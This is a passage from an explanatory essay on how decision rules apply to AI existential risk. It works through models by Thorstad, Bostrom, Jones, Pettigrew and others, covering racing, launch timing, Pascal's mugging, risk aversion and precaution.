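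Racing does have a threshold, a risk of catastrophe above which it isn't worthwhile, and that threshold may fall in the range where people disagree. Suppose a country that races would cut the chance of a hostile rival building advanced AI first from 60% to 20%, but double the chance of an accidental catastrophe. If the rival's success would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, racing is worthwhile only if the accident risk without it is below about 4%. A government that puts that risk at 1% should therefore race, but one that puts it at 10% should not.

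In the discussion, the essayist accepted a weaker version of the claim, that precision beyond the order of magnitude probably doesn't matter. Even this version is sometimes too strong, as an economic model described below shows.

### When pessimism makes safety worth less

So far, *V* has been the same whatever the risk. But a person who thinks this century is very dangerous may expect later centuries to be dangerous too, and then getting through this one is worth less. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, works out the consequences with a model that he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity gets through has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is

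$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \cdots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks as they were. The cut adds *fr* to the chance of getting through this century. Getting through it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the rest of the future, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

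$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The risk *r* has cancelled out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century. The first adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and the second adds one point to the chance of a future worth fifty centuries.

Pessimism makes a cut of a given number of percentage points less valuable. Removing one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%. The rule that only the difference matters still holds, but the difference is multiplied by a smaller *V* when the risk is higher.

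Thorstad argues against the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In his model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. Cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and the value of each century grows steadily, from *v* for this century to 2*v* for the next, 3*v* for the third and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is still worth only half as much as the present century. If every century is instead worth *v*, cutting the risk by a tenth in all of them is worth five-ninths of a century.

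### If the danger passes

Most people who give high estimates of the risk this century think that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, and that the risk will be much lower afterwards if humanity survives.

The result is very different if the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v*, whatever the present risk is. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth ten centuries, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth twenty centuries if it starts at 20% but two if it starts at 2%, so a pessimist has more reason to act than an optimist.

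The dangerous period has to be short, though. If it lasts *N* centuries, the value of the cut is

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

where *r*ₗ is the risk per century once the danger has passed. The first term is never more than one century. The second contains (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1), the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, which shrinks quickly as *N* grows. For a 10% cut in a risk of 20%, Thorstad gives these values, in centuries:

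| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(His text gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16.)

He doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. If new technology causes the present danger, more powerful technology could make the future more dangerous. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser lacks detail. Uniting all countries, for example, might make a government care about at most twenty times as many people as it does now, and he thinks much larger changes would be necessary. Another argument is that richer societies will spend more on safety, but some safety technology is itself dangerous. A device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect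 them towards it.

A reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of the argument, replied that a constant risk of even 0.01% per century gives humanity practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. The reader found this absurd, because engineers routinely reduce the chance of failure by enormous factors, and a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to destroy than an aeroplane. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because engineers made aeroplanes safe partly by studying crashes. But the reader is right that a permanent minimum level of risk is a strong assumption. If the risk halved every century, humanity might never suffer a catastrophe, and the value of surviving this century would have no upper limit.

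Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, which many of the people he is answering consider the most likely way for it to end. His result therefore doesn't refute them, but it does show that their argument needs both a high estimate of risk for this century and a reason to expect safety afterwards.

### Surgery or roulette?

In his early work, Nick Bostrom argued for caution by counting all the people who might live in the future. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people alive now. They will all die without a medical breakthrough, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

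His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it gives everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, it kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately, with a risk *x* of the bad outcome, raises life expectancy compared with never launching it if

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

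which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. The figure also assumes there is no third option. A 90% risk passes the test, but waiting ten years to reduce the risk to 10% would be much better.

Bostrom's next model includes waiting. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but in the meantime about one person in forty dies each year. It pays to wait as long as the risk is above

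$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + s}$$

where *m*₀ is the present death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *s* is the rate at which the risk shrinks. (If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *s* = −ln(1 − *g*).) For a risk that starts at 50%, the formula gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
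| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic, for instance by giving less weight to years in the distant future and allowing safety research to speed up once a finished system exists to study. In many of these versions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it. He warns that real pauses can go wrong, for example by moving the work to less careful countries, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

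### Objections to the surgery argument

Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected most strongly to its omission of future people. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If medieval people had 40 years left on average, then in the simple model a 5% chance of 1,400 years would have been worth more to them, at 70 expected years. They should therefore have accepted a 95% chance of extinction to get it, and if they had, almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

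Bostrom replied that he doesn't believe only existing people matter. He wanted to see what follows from one part of a more complicated morality, and he thinks governments in practice come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means that anyone using the 97% as a limit on acceptable risk should first decide how much future people count.

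The other existential risks that build up while humanity waits could greatly change when it should launch AGI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs them against the risk of launching, from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. Suppose these other risks come to 0.1% a year and a successful launch would end them. If safety research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to about 0.9%, compared with 19% under Bostrom's formula. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years instead of 9. With slower safety research the acceptable risk is higher, and Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity.

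The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom's models do leave out most of what people want besides long and pleasant lives, such as for the world to continue.

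In reply to a similar comment, Bostrom said that a surgical patient makes the final decision and that his analysis only informs it. But whoever decides when to launch is choosing for eight billion people with different interests. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, then by the waiting formula someone with about 10 years left should launch at a risk of 48%, while someone with about 70 years left should wait until it is 11%.

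### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI makes people 10% richer for every year they use it, and each of those years carries the same small risk of extinction. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Using AI for another year brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss is worth 6%, so they should keep using AI, but if the risk is 2%, the loss is worth 12% and they should stop at once.

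Here an estimate must be more precise than an order of magnitude, because confusing 1% with 2% leads to the wrong decision. At 1%, how long people should keep using the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value for them, which economists measure with *γ*. When *γ* = 1, doubling someone's income does as much good whether they are poor or rich, and people should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would face a one in three chance of extinction. When *γ* = 2, extra money soon adds little while life becomes more valuable, so they should stop after four and a half years. They would then be 57% richer and would have taken a total risk of about 4%.

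In a second model, humanity faces the whole risk at the moment it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking:

| What AI brings | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth hardly raises the limit, because money can improve people's lives only so much. The limit rises greatly if people live longer, since a lower death rate directly offsets a risk of death.

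That is also why Bostrom's limits are so high. Most of the gap between Jones's 4.9% and Bostrom's 97% comes from their assumptions about how AI will affect human lifespans. Disagreement about economics could explain only a much smaller part. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would soon cure ageing should use a limit much closer to 5%.

Giving more weight to future years can lower or raise the limit on acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. In the case of infinite consumption with *γ* = 2, Jones finds that the extra weight lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI also halves death rates, the extra weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The 91% partly reflects an assumption that birth rates stay the same, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In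 a simpler example without that growth, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's chance of dying is 10% in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower his limits. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which Houlden (2024) added in an extension of the model. After Houlden corrected a coding error in 2025, the results included cases where a pause is the best choice.

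### When is it worth finding out more?

The project discussed earlier, which would gain 1 or lose 20, has a threshold of 4.8%. The government estimates the risk at 10%, so it should stop the project. A hypothetical study would reveal whether the true risk is 1% or 19%, which are equally likely. If the risk is 19%, the government still stops the project. If it is 1%, the government lets the project go ahead, with an expected gain of 0.99 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79. The study is therefore worth half of 0.79, or about 40% of what the project would gain.

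Now suppose the study could only yield a risk estimate of 6% or 14%. The government would stop the project either way, so the study would not help with this decision. More research on p(doom) is most useful to people whose range of plausible figures includes the threshold at which they would change their decision.

The answer also has to come in time to affect the decision. A government can often stop a project first and study it afterwards, since it can lift a ban but can't undo a catastrophe. Bostrom worries that a temporary ban may become permanent by default, in which case the project's benefits are lost despite the study.

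He also models what happens when developers can test a finished system. At first they think its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. By Bayes' rule, one pass lowers the average to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%.

A single crude test like this could settle the matter for someone who would launch at a risk of 30%. Someone whose threshold is 4.8% would need eight passes in a row, if the system gets no safer between tests. Bostrom concludes that developers should launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The tests are useful only if the results can change the decision, so a company that would launch even after a failure learns something from testing but doesn't benefit from it.

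## What if maximising expected value is the wrong rule?

If we maximise expected value, a one in a million chance of saving a million lives is exactly as good as saving one life for certain. Someone who would rather save the one life isn't necessarily confused, and philosophers have developed other rules that allow this preference. The choice of rule matters for existential risk because the stakes are enormous and the probabilities are sometimes tiny and often unknown.

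### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to repay him tomorrow by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. In happy days, the expected gain is

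$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ quadrillion}}{10 \text{ quadrillion}} - 1 = 99$$

Pascal can't find a mistake in this, so he hands over the wallet. The story is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because heaven would be infinitely good, but nothing in the mugger's offer is infinite.

Pascal may have gone wrong in choosing his probability. When the mugger first offers to repay him in money, Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to getting 100 livres back but a far lower one to getting 20,000. When the mugger offers magical rewards, Pascal gives every promise the same probability, however large the reward. If he had been as suspicious of large magical rewards as he was of large repayments, he might have found a promise ten times as generous at least ten times less believable, and the mugger would have gained nothing by raising his offer. But it is hard to show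 that a reasonable person's probabilities must always fall that fast.

Arguments about humanity's future can have the same structure. Ten billion people living for a billion years would add up to 10¹⁹ years of life, so raising the chance of such a future by one in a quadrillion would be worth 10,000 years of life in expectation. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub wants a pint. He doesn't need magic, because almost any everyday act has a tiny chance of affecting humanity's long-term future.

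### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, no matter how much is at stake. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion is below that, so under Monton's rule he can refuse to hand over his wallet.

A rule of ignoring tiny probabilities is hard to apply because an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, and someone who ignored them all would place no value on the ten years. Dividing up time raises a similar problem. Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of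 existential catastrophe over a century is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1 in 5 million per hour. Someone who considered each hour separately and ignored any probability below one in a million would ignore the entire risk.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. This deals with the problem of how outcomes are described, because ten happy years count as good however finely we divide that outcome into more specific ones.

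It still leaves a sharp cutoff. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who exclude a possibility become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and an equal risk of something far worse. Suppose a government's threshold is one in a million, and astronomers find an asteroid with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing everyone. That is 4,000 expected deaths, but the government would spend nothing to deflect the asteroid.

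### Why every alternative has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas show that tiny probabilities also cause trouble for rules other than maximising expected value. Suppose you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Then he offers a hundred years at 99.8%, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by a thousandth of its value. Each swap seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them your chance of getting any extra life is less than 1 in 10²¹.

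Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every swap "reckless". They call someone who refuses at some point "timid", because she turns down any increase in the reward, however large, to avoid a very slight drop in its probability. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity is less intuitive in particular cases than it is in general. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer alters it so that when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. That seems clearly better. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person who prefers the original machine has to say that at least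 one of the changes was not an improvement.

One might defend timidity by claiming that value has an upper limit. But then the importance of ending extreme poverty on Earth could depend on what happened long ago in distant galaxies, since enough happy lives there might already have brought the universe close to the limit.

Recklessness also has unwelcome consequences. Beckstead and Thomas argue that under reckless theories, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any certain finite reward, as in Pascal's wager.

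*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that recklessness, which it calls fanaticism, is still the better choice. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but he argues that people who reject such bets face worse problems, such as having to let events in ancient Egypt affect which charity is better today. His arguments don't assume that expected value is the right rule.

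He also doubts that anyone's intuitions about tiny probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason to distrust a gut feeling about odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. They are also a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that the odds are 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and not 1 in 10²⁰⁰, and the expected value depends on which figure is right.

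### Is a 10% risk of extinction a Pascal's mugging?

Some people dismiss all work on existential risk as a Pascal's mugging. The online essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, said 10%, 20% or 50%, and a few said 99%. Nobody said 1 in a sextillion and added that it was still worth worrying about because of all the future people. The essay's own guess is about 1%, which is roughly the share of people who have red hair.

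A 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths among people alive today. A treaty that cut the risk to 9% would have a 1 in 100 chance of making the difference. No sensible threshold would exclude either number, and the case for the treaty doesn't need any future people. (One person's own chance of making the difference may be tiny, which is a separate problem.)

The essay gives two reasons to distrust reasoning about tiny probabilities. First, if we consider odds of 1 in a sextillion, we must also consider absurd possibilities that favour the opposite conclusion, such as extinction being good because it would let a species of blissfully happy crabs evolve. Second, when people compare many options, they have often overestimated the value of the one that looks best, and this error is likely to be larger when the options are more speculative.

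### Can someone just assume 1%?

Tiny probabilities return when people argue that reducing the risk has astronomical value. In David Thorstad's model, that depends on whether humanity becomes much safer after this century. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% per century, which makes surviving this century worth 5 centuries. She gives the other 1% to its falling to one in a million, which would make survival worth a million centuries. Her expected value is then

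$$0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 10{,}005$$

and nearly all of it comes from the 1%.

Thorstad objects to giving extreme claims "nontrivial" probabilities like this without extensive argument. Someone could just as easily give a cautious-sounding 1% to a joke hypothesis, such as a future in which everybody is tied up and made to listen to carols. If the probability of lasting safety were actually one in a billion, that possibility would add only a thousandth of a century to the total.

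Defenders of the calculation reply that they and Thorstad disagree partly about whether lasting safety is an extreme claim. They argue that people want to survive and will probably keep working at it, while nobody is working towards compulsory carols. They also say that showing the hypothesis is unlikely isn't enough, because the calculation already assumes a 99% chance that it is false.

They are right about that, but it makes Thorstad's demand more pressing. If the result depends on whether a number is 1% or one in a billion, somebody has to argue for the number. His complaint has less force against a 10% risk of catastrophe this century, because people have argued at length for and against that figure.

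### Giving worse outcomes extra weight

People can also reject expected value when none of the probabilities is tiny. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* gives the example of choosing between two bird reserves. At one you are certain to find 10 new species, and at the other you have a 60% chance of finding 20 and a 40% chance of finding none. The second reserve has the higher expected number, 12, but plenty of people would choose the certain 10, and that doesn't seem unreasonable.

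The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, called risk-weighted expected utility, allows this. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with values *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. Start from the worst, and add each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well:

$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The function *r* represents a person's attitude to risk and rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², improvements that might not happen count for less. The second bird reserve is then worth 0.6² × 20 = 7.2, less than 10.

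Now suppose that if humanity avoids extinction, it has a 75% chance of a good future worth +100 and a 25% chance of a miserable one worth −200. Extinction is worth 0. The two rules disagree about whether survival is better than extinction:

$$\text{Expected value: } -200 + 0.75 \times 300 = 25$$

$$\text{Squared probabilities: } -200 + 0.75^2 \times 300 = -31.25$$

With expected value, survival is better than extinction if the good future is more than 67% likely, but squaring the probabilities raises that threshold to 82%.

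Risk aversion of this kind doesn't stop Pascal's mugger. Squaring a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion gives 1 in 10³², so the mugger has to promise more than 10³² happy days. Beckstead and Thomas point out that Buchak's rule is reckless unless utility has an upper limit.

### Pettigrew's argument

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) uses Buchak's rule to challenge longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is the most urgent priority. He imagines a donor who can give either to a charity that lowers the risk of extinction or to one that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. He assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a very long happy future and 1 in 10 million to an equally long miserable one, which would be as bad as the happy one is good. By far the most likely future is a mediocre one.

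Expected value favours preventing extinction, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Pettigrew then tries *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.6, a moderate degree of risk aversion. Someone with this attitude would rather create 35 happy lives for certain than have an even chance of creating 100. The weights of the two extreme futures become

$$\text{Happy: } (10^{-5})^{1.6} = 10^{-8} \qquad \text{Miserable: } 1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1.6} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

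The miserable future now counts 16 times as much as the happy one, so the donor should prefer the charity that works for painless extinction. Pettigrew gets the same result whether the risk of extinction is 1% or Ord's one in six, so a better estimate of that risk wouldn't change which charity the donor should prefer.

Pettigrew thinks that even people who aren't risk-averse may have to accept this conclusion. Suppose you are organising a party during a pandemic and can pay for either air filters or better food. You would accept the risk of infection to have better food, but most of your guests are more cautious. Pettigrew thinks you should buy the filters. If decisions that could harm others should give extra weight to the most cautious people they affect, then decisions about humanity's future should be cautious too.

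Pettigrew does not recommend extinction. He says the conclusion seems wrong to him but that he can't find the mistake in the argument. He leaves open whether the moral theory that longtermists often use is at fault.

### Replies to Pettigrew

A natural reply is that the happy future would be more good than the miserable one would be bad. Great art and science might add value beyond the pleasure they give, and the miserable future might contain nothing equally bad to offset them. Pettigrew calculates that for someone slightly less risk-averse, with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, preventing extinction is the better choice if such things make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. With *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.6, the threshold rises to about 8.5 times. His result is therefore quite sensitive to judgments that nobody knows how to make precisely.

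Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that people who fear a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. In the earlier example, moving 5 percentage points of probability from the miserable future to extinction raises the risk-weighted value from −31.25 to −15.75, while moving them to the good future raises it to −8. However risk-averse someone is, preventing misery directly is better than hastening extinction for the same reduction in the chance of misery. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that a painless end isn't a realistic option. People are unlikely to give up having children voluntarily, and violent ways of hastening extinction, such as war, would make a miserable future more likely if anyone survived.

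That seems the strongest reply, though it does not refute Buchak's rule. It shows that hastening extinction would be a bad way to follow the rule, but not that a risk-averse person should be glad humanity is likely to survive.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also reject the inference that we should be cautious because other people are. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a lead hiker has to decide whether to keep climbing in bad weather for a great view. She can't consult the others on the rope, but she knows that a few of them are cautious enough to prefer going down. Many people will agree with Pettigrew that she should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it is more natural to explain this by a duty not to expose people to serious risks without their consent, though they don't claim that this duty exists. It would explain the case without giving the most cautious people extra weight. It would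 also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how cautious the patient is.

Future people raise a further difficulty, because our choices affect who they will be. A woman might have to choose between having a child in her twenties, who has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and having a different child in her thirties, who is certain to be fairly satisfied. If the first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up to love risk, then whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that there is no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk that both respects them plausibly and works when the population can vary.

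Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, makes a more general case against risk aversion. He argues that if people thought of each choice as part of a long series, all but the most risk-averse would want to maximise expected value every time. If you faced the choice between bird reserves a hundred times, always taking the gamble would give you about a 97% chance of finding more species in total than always playing safe. This result depends on the gambles being independent. Decisions that all depend on whether humanity has a good future will turn out well or badly together, so a long series of them offers much less protection.

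Buchak's rule has another odd consequence, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh illustrate with two planets. Civilisation has a 70% chance of leading to utopia on both and a 30% chance of leading to dystopia on both. Each utopia is worth 100, each dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With squared probabilities, this gamble has a negative value on either planet, so a risk-averse humanity would choose extinction for itself. Before going extinct, it could wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there too, which has a 50% chance of being possible. Going extinct at once has a risk-weighted value of −2, while waiting has a value of −15.5, even though waiting might prevent a gamble that humanity considers unacceptable. This happens because waiting adds a middling outcome, with nobody on either planet, which reduces the weight on the best outcome by a larger proportion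 than the weight on the worst.

### When nobody knows the probability

Buchak's rule and expected value both require a single probability. A person asked for her p(doom) may reply "somewhere between 1% and 5%" and refuse to be more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the standard theory. On this view, her opinion is the whole range, and by answering 3% she would claim knowledge that she doesn't have.

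The earlier project gains 1 if it goes well and loses 20 in a catastrophe, so it is worth stopping if the risk is above 4.8%. If her range were 6–14%, stopping would be better at every probability in it, and she wouldn't need to choose one. With a range of 1–5%, the better option depends on the probability, because the project has an expected gain of 0.79 at 1% and an expected loss of 0.05 at 5%. Under a permissive rule, she may go ahead or stop. Under a cautious rule, she compares the options by their lowest expected values in the range, so she should stop. Someone who settled on 3% would expect a gain of 0.37 and go ahead.

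The cautious rule fits a common attitude called ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each hold 100 balls, each red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mixture in the other. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this, because they would have to think that red and black are each less than 50% likely to be drawn from the unknown urn. A range of probabilities can explain it. If red might be anywhere from 30% to 70% likely, then so might black, and the cautious rule values a bet on either colour at 30%, compared with 50% for the known urn.

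The philosopher Adam Elga has objected that such people can turn down free money. Suppose someone offers them a 40p ticket that pays £1 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and then another 40p ticket that pays £1 if the same ball is black. They value each ticket at 30p, so they refuse both, although buying both would have guaranteed a profit of 20p. They can avoid this if they know about both offers in advance and consider them together. But decisions about existential risk often come one at a time, and nobody knows what the next one will be.

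### Maximin and precaution

The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without using any probabilities. It is absurd as a general rule, since it would forbid crossing the road to buy lunch if the worst result of staying at home were hunger, because crossing could be fatal.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he takes three conditions from John Rawls and adds the last one below. Maximin is reasonable if:

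- decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes
- they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic

Advanced AI may meet some of these conditions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, would presumably accept that there are no reliable probabilities, though they oppose the restrictions that maximin would support. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy person with plenty of money might care little about faster growth, but someone dying of a disease that AI could cure would care a great deal.

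The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more doubtful about precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. He later wrote in *Maximin* (2020) that maximin is usually a terrible rule for regulators. He allows that it can make sense when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, but warns that it is hard to defend if removing the danger is very costly or means giving up very large gains.

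Precaution can also support opposite policies, and people on each side can sincerely call theirs the precautionary one. Suppose that building advanced AI soon carries a 1–10% risk of catastrophe, while waiting carries a 5–8% risk from other threats, such as engineered pandemics, that the AI would have removed. A government that judges each option by the highest risk in its range should wait, because 8% is lower than 10%. If biologists then find that pandemics might be more dangerous than they thought, and the range for waiting widens to 5–12%, the same government should build. Strict maximin favours neither option, because the worst case is extinction either way.

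### What survives under every rule?

Suppose three projects each gain 1 if they go well, but differ in what might go wrong. For the rule that uses a range, suppose their respective risks are 6–14%, 1–5% and at most 1 in 10 quadrillion.

| Rule | 10% risk of losing 20 | 3% risk of losing 20 | 1 in 10 quadrillion risk of losing 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Stop | Go ahead | Stop |
| Ignoring tiny probabilities | Stop | Go ahead | Go ahead |
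| Squared probabilities | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Lowest expected value in a range | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Maximin | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Anyone who puts the risk of such a project at 10% should stop it, whichever rule they follow. At 3%, the choice of rule matters as much as the estimate, so people who agree on the risk can reasonably disagree about the project. The case against the last project depends on taking a tiny probability seriously, so that kind of argument shouldn't be the only reason for a policy.

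Making a good future more likely, by reducing the probability of both extinction and permanent misery, counts as an improvement under expected value, Buchak's rule and the cautious rule for ranges. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities would agree if the change were large enough for her to count. Strict maximin is the exception, because cutting a risk from 10% to 1% leaves the worst case unchanged. Under that rule the cut isn't worth even a small sacrifice, which is a good reason to reject the rule. Preventing extinction alone doesn't have as much support as making a good future more likely, because Pettigrew's donor would want to know what kind of future the survivors would have.

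Under Buchak's rule, it is sometimes better to turn down free information before making a decision, because the information could be misleading. A government that follows this rule can't assume that another study of the risk is worth having, even if the study is free and causes no delay.

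## What can one person change, and what does that ask of them?

Suppose someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% is thinking of changing careers to work on reducing it. How much good she would do depends on the probability that humanity survives only because of her. That probability may be tiny even if the risk of extinction is 10%.

### The chance of making the difference

People sometimes dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging, and others reply that it can't be one because p(doom) is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks both are wrong. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a 1 in a bajillion chance that he can, and he points out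 that the coin decides the fate of 10 bajillion people. He adds that this can't be a mugging, because hell is 50% likely. It plainly is one, because the chance that giving him your wallet changes the result is tiny.

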